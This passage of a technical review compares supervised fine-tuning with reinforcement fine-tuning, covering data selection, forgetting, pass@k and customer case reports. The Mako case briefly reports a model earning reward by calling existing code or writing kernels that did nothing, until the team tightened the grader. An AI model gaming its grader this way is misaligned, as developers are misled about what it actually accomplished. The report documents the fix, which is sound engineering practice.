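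Repeating prompts does little harm, up to a point. Bauer and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues' study of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in which up to about 25 passes through the same mathematics problems worked nearly as well as using new ones. They also cite LIMR, in which Li and colleagues estimated how much each problem contributed to learning. Training on about 1,400 problems selected this way worked as well as training on the full set of 8,500.

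Selection can make an even bigger difference when the full dataset is poor. In *HybridResearcher*, Yoon, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions that require both a database query and a web search. They generated 21,000 tasks for reinforcement learning and kept about 700. They discarded tasks that the model always or never solved, removed ambiguous ones, and balanced the remaining task types. The agent scored 23.8% after SFT. Reinforcement learning on the selected tasks raised its score to 27.2%, while training on all 21,000 lowered it to 21.0%.

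One reason is that 71% of answer groups in the small set contained answers with different scores, compared with 38% in the full set. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of removing bad questions, and the test had only 120 questions. It also doesn't show that a developer could start with 700 tasks, because selecting them required a pool 30 times as large and trial runs to measure difficulty.

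### Buying labels only where they help

A developer with many prompts but few labels can sample several answers to each unlabeled prompt. If most of them agree, training treats the majority answer as correct. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this works at first and then fails, because training reinforces the model's mistakes and the majority answers become less accurate. The paper's method, CARE, obtains a real label only where it would change training the most.

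Suppose five of eight answers say 12 and three say 15. Majority voting treats 12 as correct, which gives each 12 an advantage of +0.77 and each 15 an advantage of −1.29. If 15 is correct, a real label reverses every sign. If both answers are wrong, the real label sets all the advantages to zero, which removes the bad signal without providing a good one. Wang, Lu and colleagues measure the value of a label by the distance between the advantages from the vote and those from the real label. This distance is $2\sqrt{8} \approx 5.7$ if 15 is correct and $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ if both answers are wrong. CARE has to predict it before anyone supplies the label, so it trains small classifiers on signals such as the spread of answers and their length.

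The team trained on a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems and averaged the results over six tests:

| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority vote only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Real labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Real labels for 20% chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
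| Real labels for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Adding labels for randomly chosen problems barely improved on majority voting. Bad votes were probably the reason, rather than labels having little value, since training on only the labelled problems worked better than adding the votes. CARE keeps only the votes it classifies as reliable and drops many other problems, so its lead comes partly from avoiding wrong labels. Labelling 20% of 17,000 problems still requires about 3,400 labels for each pass through the data.

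### Small sets of demonstrations

SFT can also work with little data. LIMO and s1, two projects from early 2025, achieved strong results in mathematical reasoning with SFT on about a thousand demonstrations. Both used demonstrations that contained long reasoning and were carefully selected for qualities such as difficulty and variety. As with the small-data results for RFT, a thousand examples are unlikely to teach a model mathematics but may be enough to bring out what it learned in pretraining. A fair comparison of SFT and RFT should match the quality of the demonstrations as well as their number.

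*Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) presents FEST, a method that trains on 128 randomly chosen demonstrations and about 46,000 problems that have only a final answer. FEST uses GRPO on the 46,000 problems. For the demonstrations, it uses a DPO-style loss that treats the demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. A demonstration has less influence on training as its probability under the model rises relative to that of the rejected attempt, which limits overfitting.

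With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the GRPO version of FEST averaged 42.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 39.8% for GRPO alone. Adding ordinary SFT on the 128 demonstrations, with a similarly declining weight, gave 39.9%, so the demonstrations helped only when the model also learned from its own attempts at the same problems. With two other random sets of 128, FEST reached 41.3% and 41.2%. Using 128 worked solutions in FEST therefore added about 1.4 to 2.6 points. SFT alone on the 128 was not competitive, which suggests that the success of LIMO and s1 doesn't extend to a much smaller random sample and a small model.

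### Whether a dozen examples are enough

Addair and Garg (2025) of Predibase, which sells fine-tuning services, write in *How Reinforcement Learning Beats Supervised Fine-Tuning When Data is Scarce* that RFT can achieve meaningful gains "with as few as a dozen examples". They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two tasks with 10, 100 and 1,000 examples.

In Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, RFT beat the untrained model's step-by-step reasoning by 18% with 10 examples and by 60% with 100. SFT did badly at every training set size. However, its demonstrations came from a program that searches for solutions and apparently contained only the finished equation, so the SFT model had to learn to state the answer without the intermediate reasoning that the RFT model could use. A program can also generate unlimited Countdown problems and check the answers, so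 a shortage of examples would never arise in practice.

The second task was LogiQA, a multiple-choice test of logic. With 10 examples, RFT did best, while SFT overfitted and scored below the untrained model. From 100 examples onward, SFT was ahead. Step-by-step reasoning hardly helped the untrained model on this task, which left RFT less to improve. Addair and Garg therefore recommend RFT over SFT when there are fewer than about 100 labelled examples, a much narrower claim than the one about a dozen examples.

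Other experiments support the claim only under certain conditions. Training on one problem was enough to improve Qwen models that could already nearly solve it, although much of that gain didn't depend on a correct label. In the counting task, training on 100 easy problems made the model worse. Developers can't predict which of these will happen, so they need test data too. With 10 test questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points, too large for most real improvements to be detectable. Bauer and colleagues used 200 to 500 test questions to evaluate models trained on as few as 100.

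### The answers behind the examples

In the one-problem experiment, each batch contained 128 copies of the same problem, and the model answered each copy eight times, for a total of 1,024 answers per step. The table gives similar calculations for the other runs. For the first two runs, it also gives the number of steps at the best MATH-500 checkpoint.

| Run | Labelled training prompts | Steps | Sampled answers |
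|---|---|---|---|
| One-example RLVR, sail problem | 1 | 1,860 | 1.90 million |
| Same model, larger set | 1,209 | 1,160 | 1.19 million |
| Bauer and colleagues, counting | 100 to 500 | 300 | 19,200 |
| Addair and Garg, Countdown | 1,000 | 1,000 | 64,000 to 512,000 |
| FEST | 46,000, including 128 demonstrations | 600 | 1.23 million |

The range for Countdown reflects the 8 to 64 answers per prompt that Addair and Garg describe as usual.

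The run with one problem used 60% more answers than the run with 1,209 problems and scored slightly lower (74.0% against 75.2%). Most of the improvement took far fewer answers. Training on a number theory problem raised the same model's score from 36.0% to 64.0% in 20 steps, or about 20,000 answers, but the model reached roughly the same score with no reward. The further ten points, which depended on a correct label, took up to 1.9 million answers.

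If a label costs $5, the single-problem run saves about $6,000 by not needing the other 1,208 labels. But it needs about 717,000 more answers, so it is cheaper overall only if generating, grading and training on an answer costs less than about 0.8 cents. The cost should be well below that for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an exact-match grader, but it may not be for a large model whose answers need a second model to grade them.

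## Tests outside the training task: transfer, forgetting and new abilities

A developer can't tell from a high score on the trained task whether the model will still do well when the task changes, has lost other skills, or can now solve problems it couldn't solve before. Researchers have compared SFT and reinforcement learning on all three, though mostly with puzzles and academic benchmarks rather than customers' tasks.

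### Transfer to changed rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and tested it under different rules. One task is a card game in which the model combines the numbers on four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model navigates city streets, using compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. Further tests keep the rules but change the pictures, from black suits to red ones or from New York to other cities.

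Chu and colleagues first trained every model with some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or PPO, using the same amount of compute for each.

| Test | Before further training | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new rule | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new rule | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new commands | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new commands | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
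| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. But RL gained only 3 to 11 points under new rules, and the largest gaps between the two methods come from the drop in SFT's scores. The SFT model's 1.3% is probably lower than it would have scored by choosing directions at random, so it was most likely still answering with compass points.

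RL's gains also depended on feedback that many RFT jobs don't provide. After each attempt, the checker returned a comment as well as a score, and the model could try again. RL raised the score under the new card rule by 6.0 points with up to ten checks per problem, but by 0.5 points with one check, which is closer to an ordinary RFT run.

The results of RL also depended on how much SFT came before it. Without any SFT, every RL run on the card game failed because the model rambled instead of giving an answer that the checker could read. After too much SFT, RL could no longer restore performance under the new rule. A developer using both methods who expects the rules to change should therefore stop SFT soon after the model has learned the output format.

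SFT can also transfer well. In Sagtani and Garg's experiment, it improved results on new problem variants far more than GRPO did. Chu and colleagues' demonstrations covered only one version of each rule, but a developer who knows which rules will change can write demonstrations for several versions.

### Removing the examples that harm transfer

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attributes RL's advantage to the examples it learns from. GRPO learns only from groups with mixed results, so medium-difficulty prompts dominate its training. SFT learns from every demonstration, including those for problems the model can't solve.

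Lu and colleagues tested this on Qwen models that process images. The models learned to name objects in photographs or to locate an object from a description. The researchers sampled eight answers to each training example and called it easy if all were right, hard if none were, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT separately on equal numbers of each kind. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on hard examples raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it by 14.1 points on artistic pictures of the same kinds of object. Training on medium examples raised the two scores by 7.3 and 1.4 points.

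Longer runs compared GRPO with SFT on different parts of the data. The table gives accuracy on ordinary photographs and average accuracy on four tests with unfamiliar images or descriptions. The starting averages are calculated from the individual scores.

| Training | Photographs, 7B model | Unfamiliar tests, 7B model | Unfamiliar tests, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 78.3% | 59.1% | 57.7% |
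| SFT on all examples | 93.7% | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| GRPO on all examples | 90.8% | 59.5% | 58.3% |
| SFT on medium examples | 92.2% | 60.4% | 59.0% |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 91.4% | 61.1% | 59.4% |

(The paper prints 62.1% for the 7B model trained on easy and medium examples, but its four scores average 61.1%.)

SFT on medium examples therefore slightly more than closed the gap. Adding easy examples helped further, although GRPO learns nothing from those, so the benefit seems to come from leaving out the hard ones. Hard examples made up only 13.5% of the full dataset, and even at 5% they lowered accuracy on artistic pictures by 3.7 points. GRPO barely improved on the starting model in the unfamiliar tests, so here, too, much of RL's advantage over ordinary SFT was that it didn't make the model worse.

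The result is consistent with Chaudhry's finding that a similar filter didn't help rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Rejection sampling never trains on problems that the model can't solve, so the filter had no harmful examples to remove. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the correct answers came from the dataset, whether or not the model could have produced them.

Ordinary SFT did well when the demonstrations contained good reasoning. Lu and colleagues used a larger model to write about 6,400 correct solutions to school science and mathematics questions. Across six reasoning tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.1% after GRPO, 53.9% after SFT on all the solutions, and 55.3% after SFT on only the medium ones.

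Changing the training loss is another way to limit the influence of hard examples. Jiang and colleagues describe DFT, which counteracts SFT's strong pull towards unlikely text by multiplying each token's loss by the probability $p$ that the model gives the token. SFT pushes the token's logit, the raw number behind the probability, with a force of $1-p$, and DFT reduces this to $p(1-p)$. For a token with a 1% probability, the force falls from 0.99 to 0.0099, while for one with a 50% probability it falls from 0.5 to 0.25. This protects the model from unlikely tokens, but the model also learns little from them, which is a drawback if the demonstration contains something it doesn't know.

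Filtering has the same drawback. It removes the hard problems, which defeats the purpose if those problems are the reason for training, as they were in Sagtani and Garg's task. Filtering suits a developer whose model already solves most of the problems and has to keep working on unfamiliar inputs. In the object-naming task, filtering followed by SFT was 4.9 times as fast as GRPO, including the time to sample the eight answers.

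### How much the model forgets

Training on one task can damage unrelated skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use. They used either SFT on correct demonstrations or GRPO with a right-or-wrong score and no drift penalty. They then tested the model on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming. Because forgetting depends on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and keeping old skills.

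As accuracy on the new task rose, performance on the old benchmarks stayed almost flat with GRPO but fell substantially with SFT. This drop was steepest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses elsewhere. On science questions, SFT produced the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a larger model didn't solve the problem.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, report a similar difference in a model from the company Cohere. They trained it to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords, then tested it on mathematics, which was absent from the training data. The SFT training used answers written by GPT-OSS-120B, while in RL the smaller GPT-OSS-20B scored the model's own answers against a checklist.

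| Training | Instruction following (IFEval) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 87.6% | 35.7% |
| SFT on the larger model's answers | 81.9% | 83.6% | 31.8% |
| RL, scored by the smaller model | 84.2% | 89.6% | 39.3% |
| RL, scored by exact checks | 88.9% | 87.8% | 36.8% |

SFT lowered the model's MATH-500 score by 4.0 points, or about 20 of the 500 problems. The AIME result is less certain because the test has only 30 problems. RL with exact checks left both mathematics scores almost unchanged. This suggests that RL preserved the model's mathematical ability, but it is weak evidence that practice in following instructions reliably improves it. The comparison also covers only one model and one source of demonstrations.

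### Why on-policy training stays closer to the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that many different models can solve the new task equally well, and RL tends to find one close to the original. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. It uses its favourite wording in 30% of its answers, a second wording in 9% and a third in 1%. Removing the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 75%, 22.5% and 2.5%. This is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that makes the model always right. For any distribution $q$ that contains only correct answers,

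$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid \text{correct})\big) - \ln \pi_0(\text{correct}),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The last term is the same for every $q$, and the one before it is zero only for the rescaled distribution. The minimum distance is therefore $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$. If SFT instead trains the model to give a demonstration in the third wording every time, the distance is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. Both models are always right, but the second has moved five times as far.

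When correct answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, only the model's own correct answers contribute to a policy-gradient step. The step therefore moves the model towards its current distribution restricted to correct answers and rescaled. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this step leads to the model closest to the starting one among those that always answer correctly, under idealized assumptions that neural networks don't fully satisfy.

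Their experiments support the link between distance and forgetting. The KL divergence on the new task's prompts accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models, and for 96% in a small image experiment. In the image experiment, the network could label an even handwritten digit with any even digit and an odd one with any odd digit, which made many sets of labels equally correct. When the researchers chose the labels closest to the network's existing outputs, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. The learned distribution therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm.

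They also tested whether RL forgets less because it learns from wrong answers, as Lai and colleagues had proposed. On the science questions, training only on correct answers newly sampled from the model preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. A preference method that used wrong answers, but drew all its examples from a fixed dataset, forgot about as much as SFT. This suggests that RL forgets less because of on-policy sampling.

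Models can still forget with on-policy training. When Lu and colleagues trained all the parameters of their 7-billion-parameter model instead of a LoRA adapter, its accuracy on artistic pictures fell from 57% to about 47% with GRPO and to 28% with SFT.

For a model that has to keep many skills, these results favour RFT, or SFT on answers the model wrote itself. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning should also stay fairly close to the starting model, although it learned less than GRPO in Chaudhry's experiment. A developer who needs outside demonstrations can compare the old and new models' probabilities on the training prompts and treat a large shift as a warning of forgetting, but testing the old skills directly is safer. Forgetting matters less for a model that only does one narrow job.

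### Whether RFT adds new abilities

A rise in accuracy could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now more reliably solves those it could already solve sometimes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to distinguish between these. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a problem are correct, the standard estimate is

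$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that $k$ answers drawn at random from the $n$ include a correct one.

One team compared models trained with RLVR with the original models they were trained from, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one of the team's own training runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. Chaudhry's GRPO models also had slightly lower pass@64 than the original model, though the difference was within the margin of error.

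An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the original model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves 70 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 30. With one attempt per problem, accuracy rises from 5% to 63%. From 24 attempts onward, the original model solves more problems than the trained one, and with 128 attempts it solves almost all of them, while the trained model still solves 70.

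The original models also gave a fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote, and they could solve almost all the problems that the trained models could. In contrast, a model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek R1, by training on its solutions, did better than its original at every number of attempts, which suggests that it had learned new ways of reasoning.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

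A low pass@k doesn't prove that the model can't solve the remaining problems. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has an 88% chance of failing 128 times in a row. Yet if training raised its success rate to 90%, most users would call that a new ability. Whether a very unlikely solution counts as "already in the model" is partly a question of definition.

A high pass@k score can come from lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, which requires both the reasoning and the answer to be correct. It argues that RLVR promotes correct reasoning, and that this resolves the conflict between earlier findings.

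Guessing is unlikely to explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems from the original model and 23 of 25 from the trained model. The original models also caught up in programming, where a guess rarely passes a full set of tests. But the manual checks covered few problems, so they can't show how much guessing inflates the rest of the curves.

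Longer training may also change the result. Yue and colleagues left open whether RL would eventually overtake the original model, and *ProRL*, a 2025 study of prolonged training, argues that it can. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for training that controls the order in which problems appear. Yue and colleagues used 1,024 answers per step when they compared algorithms. At that rate, the 100 million answers used to train Beam, the recent model Lambert describes, would take nearly 100,000 steps. Their findings are therefore better evidence about a typical small RFT job than about what RL can achieve at the largest scale.

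The right number of attempts to use in a test depends on the product. If users see one answer, pass@1 matters most, and RFT can be very useful even if it adds no new ability. If the product can check its own answers, for example with unit tests, sampling many answers from the original model, without RFT, may be an alternative to training. The developer should then compare the original and fine-tuned models at the number of attempts the product can make in practice.

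### An ability that came from demonstrations

It is hard to tell whether an ability is new if the model may have been trained on something similar during pretraining. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* avoids this problem by using a specialized programming language in which the original model couldn't solve any of the tasks. The model is given three pairs of coloured grids and has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A depth-1 program applies one operation, such as a rotation, while a depth-2 program applies one operation to the result of another.

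After SFT on single operations only, GRPO didn't teach the model to combine them. Depth-2 pass@64 stayed at or below 1% in all four configurations, probably because GRPO had no successes to reinforce. In a separate check, 512 attempts at each of 500 depth-2 tasks produced no correct program, so the average success rate was almost certainly below 1 in 85,000.

Adding 100 depth-2 demonstrations to the SFT data raised pass@64 to about 18%, and adding 250 raised it to about 34%. GRPO raised the 100-demonstration model's pass@64 by a further 2.1 points, but this small gain disappeared by 512 attempts, much as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Giving partial credit for correct parts of a program didn't help either.

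The demonstrations worked only if they really required two operations. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally looks like a depth-2 program, but a single half-turn does the same thing. The three example pairs can also hide an operation. If every grid is symmetrical, a flip leaves no trace, and a shorter program fits the examples equally well. The researchers varied both conditions, using 100 depth-2 demonstrations each time:

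| Programs in the demonstrations | Examples chosen to rule out shortcuts | Ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Require two operations | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Can be replaced by one operation | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Replacing a quarter of the good demonstrations with ones that had shortcuts lowered the score to 11.4%. The skill also did not carry over well to longer programs. A model trained on 250 depth-2 demonstrations scored only 2.2% at depth 3.

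Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, found that RL can teach a model to combine skills, using nested functions where the model works out the result of applying one function to the output of another. The disagreement may come from what the models already knew, because pretraining gives them much more experience with ordinary functions and language than with this programming language. Zhang and colleagues found that RL adds abilities when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are difficult but within reach. The grid experiments also mostly had the model write programs without reasoning first, so they don't rule out that RL would work better on a model that can explore and correct itself.

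A developer whose model never succeeds in several hundred attempts should therefore collect demonstrations without shortcuts before trying a longer RFT run. In a smaller test on questions about Wikipedia articles, the same researchers ran SFT on 500 questions that needed information from two passages. The model scored 0.791 on new questions of that kind. It scored 0.752 when trained on questions that appeared to need two passages but could be answered from one, and 0.733 when trained on questions that clearly needed only one.

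## Reports from use: applications, costs and availability

Companies have mostly used RFT for narrow professional tasks with a checkable result, such as assigning diagnosis codes to a medical visit. OpenAI's use-case guide is the largest collection of results and covers eight early customers. The customers that name their model trained o1-mini or o3-mini, small reasoning models that are now far behind the best.

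Several customers report an F1 score. It combines precision $P$, the share of returned items that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of correct items that the model found:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If a model returns 10 items and 8 of them are among the 16 it should have found, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62.

| Customer | Task | What the grader checks | Before | After |
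|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChipStack | Connecting chip designs to test components | F1 on pairs of names and values | not given | about 12 points higher |
| Runloop | Writing code that uses Stripe's payment service | Layout and required function calls | not given | 12% higher |
| Milo | Turning family messages into calendar entries | Completeness, category, duplicates, conflicts | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Ambience | Assigning diagnosis codes | not given | 0.39 | 0.57 |
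| Harvey | Finding passages that bear on a legal question | F1 with approximate text matching | 0.563 | 0.677 |
| Accordance | Tax analysis | Weighted rubric | not given | 39% higher |
| SafetyKit | Content moderation | not given | 86% (F1) | 90% (F1) |

Only ChipStack gives the size of its dataset, which had fewer than 50 examples. The eighth customer, Thomson Reuters, reports that a language-model judge ranked its trained model above o3-mini and o1 in preliminary tests on legal documents.

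### Code and configurations

ChipStack's task is to connect a chip design to ready-made components that test it. Each component can have hundreds of optional signals, and most of them should stay unconnected. Both o1-mini and o3-mini improved by about 12 points, mainly because they got better at recognizing when to leave a signal unconnected. ChipStack averaged three runs of the evaluation, which reduces the noise from sampling but doesn't make up for a small number of test cases.

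Runloop's 12% improvement is harder to interpret because the total reward mixes layout with correctness. Its published grader checks the layout first and grades the code only if the layout is perfect. An answer with a stray sentence between its plan and its code scores 0.8 whatever the code does, while an answer with a perfect layout but only half of the required calls scores 0.75. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better layout.

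Milo, the only one of the eight customers to mention SFT, says that both SFT and prompting GPT-4o fell short of its standards, but gives no scores for either. After RFT, the average score rose by 5 points and the score on the most challenging scenarios rose from 0.46 to 0.71. Since the average rose so little, the model probably handled most ordinary messages well before RFT.

### Facts in a fixed format

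Ambience Healthcare trained o3-mini to choose among roughly 70,000 diagnosis codes, using the audio of a doctor's visit and the patient's record. On a test set of several hundred visits, the model's score rose from 0.39 to 0.57, while physicians scored 0.45. Ambience describes the model's lead over the 18 board-certified physicians as a 27% relative improvement ($0.12/0.45$) and suggests that the model could eliminate up to a quarter of their coding errors. If the score measures accuracy, the model made 22% fewer errors than the physicians ($0.12/0.55$).

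The comparison with physicians is better evidence about the product than about RFT. The 18-point gain over o3-mini without fine-tuning is the relevant measure of RFT, but there is no SFT model or newer general model for comparison. The low score for experienced doctors also suggests that many cases have more than one defensible code, so part of the gain may come from learning the conventions of the panel that set the answers.

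Harvey's model extracts the passages of a legal document that help answer a question. Its F1 score rose by 11 points, which the company reports as a 20% increase. Harvey also says that the trained model won or tied 93% of comparisons with GPT-4o, but this figure combines wins and ties, so it doesn't show how often the model won.

The prompt for Harvey's model calls for an empty list if no passage is relevant. However, the published grader gives every answer zero when the reference list is empty, so the model can't learn from such questions when to return an empty list.

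### Complex rules applied to cases

One of Accordance's tax problems concerns a company with four owners, one of whom sells part of her stake during the year. The rubric has 12 criteria worth 1 point in total. Dividing the company's income correctly among the owners earns 0.15, and calculating the seller's capital gain of $223,720 earns 0.10, so a model that gets one figure wrong can still earn most of the credit.

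Accordance reports a 38.89% improvement over base models but no absolute scores, so its scores could have risen from 0.36 to 0.50, for example, or from 0.60 to 0.83. Techzine's *Microsoft expands fine-tuning capabilities in Azure AI Foundry* reports that early testers in general saw a 40% improvement, which is probably Accordance's result rounded up.

SafetyKit's gain of 4 points on moderation decisions is small by comparison, but the company also wanted to simplify a complicated workflow. It aimed to replace several stages, including dozens of calls to GPT-4o, with a single trained o3-mini.

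Gains can be hard to attribute to RFT, as in the case of DraftWise, which makes software for drafting contracts. Microsoft's *Announcing new fine-tuning models and techniques in Azure AI Foundry* says that RFT improved the quality of the company's search results by 30%. Cohere's *Draftwise* credits the same 30% to Cohere's own search and text models and quotes DraftWise's chief executive saying so. Microsoft's longer account, *DraftWise helps lawyers reduce tedium, focus on strategy with Azure AI Foundry* (2025), explains that Cohere's models find example clauses and a reasoning model trained with RFT then adapts the draft to the lawyer's request. The 30% comes from DraftWise's internal benchmark, and none of the three accounts gives separate results for the two parts.

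### Agents that call tools

OpenAI's original RFT service couldn't train an agent properly, because the model had no access to outside tools during training. In the talk *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, Zi and Hang of OpenAI's fine-tuning team describe a later version that removes this limit. The model calls tools on the customer's servers while it attempts a task, and the customer's server can also return the score. Each attempt has an identifier, so the grader can look up everything the agent did, not only its final answer.

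Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, used RFT to train a model to find the files that need changing. The training data consisted of real user requests and the files each user ended up editing, and the reward was the F1 score between the model's list of files and the user's. The model improved by roughly 5 points with about 100 examples and by 10 with about 1,000. This is one of the few customer reports that compare different amounts of data. It supports the claim that RFT can help with 100 examples, but a company that has 1,000 has good reason to use them all.

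Mako trained GPT-5 on about 100 prompts to write kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors. Early in training, the model earned rewards by calling existing code or by writing kernels that did nothing. The team read sampled answers, found seven such tricks and tightened the grader against each one. The final system wrote three kernels at a time, kept the best and beat the previous state of the art by about 72%. Some of that lead may come from having three attempts.

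Cosine, another maker of coding agents, gave its model more than 30 tools and set the reward to zero for any code that failed the correctness tests. That made successes rare, so the company used larger batches to ensure that each contained some. Only when its code was correct could the model earn further points for style and for testing its work. Before training, some attempts ran to more than 100 messages, but attempts that long largely disappeared afterwards.

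Shorter attempts are a recurring benefit in these reports. Cognition's agent cut its rounds of reasoning and tool use from 8–10 to about 4, because it learned to make several calls at once. With the agent version, Ambience raised F1 by 5 points and cut response time by 18%. A developer can also encourage shorter attempts directly by stopping and penalizing any attempt that exceeds a limit on tool calls.

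OpenAI's own demonstration used FinQA, a benchmark of numerical questions about financial reports. The team made it harder by requiring the model to find the right report among about 2,800 documents with at most 10 tool calls. The validation reward rose from 0.53 to 0.65 in about 50 steps, while the model used fewer reasoning tokens and tool calls.

### Comparisons that include another method

Providers choose which customers to feature, and a company whose run failed has little reason to publicize it. The reports above show that businesses can build graders for real work and that the trained model often beats the original. Apart from Milo's remark, they don't compare RFT with SFT, so we can't tell from them whether RFT got more out of the data than SFT would have.

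Jesson compared the RFT and SFT services on three public benchmarks. The agentic coding result was the most favourable to RFT. With only two training conversations, containing 17 model responses, RFT clearly improved o4-mini, while SFT made GPT-4.1 mini worse. But GPT-4.1 mini, unlike o4-mini, doesn't reason before it answers, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with the training method.

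A flawed rubric may have contributed to RFT's failure on customer service. Jesson's grading instructions award 1.0 to a reply equal or superior to the reference, but they also award 0.5 to a reply that equals it. The grading model could therefore give an equal reply either score, which may have added noise to a run with just two training conversations. Jesson couldn't afford the further runs needed to find the cause.

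Published research more often includes a supervised baseline. In the medical experiments in *Rubrics as Rewards*, models trained with RFT scored well above models trained with SFT on expert answers, although a lenient judge supplied both the rewards and the test scores.

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning*, Ip, Myers and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict the measurement results of quantum circuits, which are sequences of operations (gates) on quantum bits (qubits). The training circuits had 1 to 5 qubits. They trained one version of the model with SFT on worked simulations that track the system's state gate by gate, and the other with the same kind of SFT followed by GRPO, using a reward that a program could check.

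The model trained with SFT alone was nearly perfect on circuits like those in training and also coped with longer gate sequences. Adding GRPO made it slightly less precise on familiar circuits but partly able to handle circuits with more qubits, on which the SFT model failed completely. This fits the pattern in which demonstrations teach a procedure and reinforcement learning makes the model somewhat more flexible.

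Despite its gain on larger systems, the GRPO model had not learned to simulate them correctly. Describing the state of $n$ qubits takes a list of $2^n$ numbers, so a sixth qubit doubles the list from 32 to 64. Both models started with a list of the wrong length. The GRPO model recovered only in its final answer, where it wrote results with the right number of digits.

Ip and colleagues also describe a rare comparison with preference training, in which Dupuis and colleagues trained one version of a model with DPO and another with GRPO to write code for quantum computers. The GRPO reward was the share of unit tests that the code passed. Only the GRPO version learned to correct its own errors in importing software modules. This makes sense because running the code reveals such errors every time, whereas a preference dataset contains them only if somebody included them.

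### What a run costs

OpenAI launched RFT on o4-mini at $100 per hour of training, according to VentureBeat. It billed for time spent on sampling, grading, updates and validation, but not for time in the queue or steps lost to a failure. Customers who used an OpenAI model as the grader paid separately for its tokens, and those who shared their training data got a 50% discount. A job like the one in the Copernicus log would take about four hours and cost around $400, excluding any grader token charges.

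Jesson published actual bills for very small jobs and estimated the cost of using all the available data:

| Task | Training responses | Training | Grading | Total | Estimate for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 10 | $50.00 | $15.07 | $65.07 | $134 (127 responses) |
| Agentic coding | 17 | $131.67 | $36.91 | $168.57 | $401 (237 responses) |
| Customer service | 23 | $151.67 | $50.19 | $201.85 | $10,591 (3,866 responses) |

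SFT on the same data cost $0.09 for extraction and $0.70 for coding. A company can easily afford $65, but the difference matters more when a developer has to try several graders and settings, since each attempt costs as much as the first. The best SFT model for data extraction was also 11 times cheaper to run than the RFT model and answered three times as fast.

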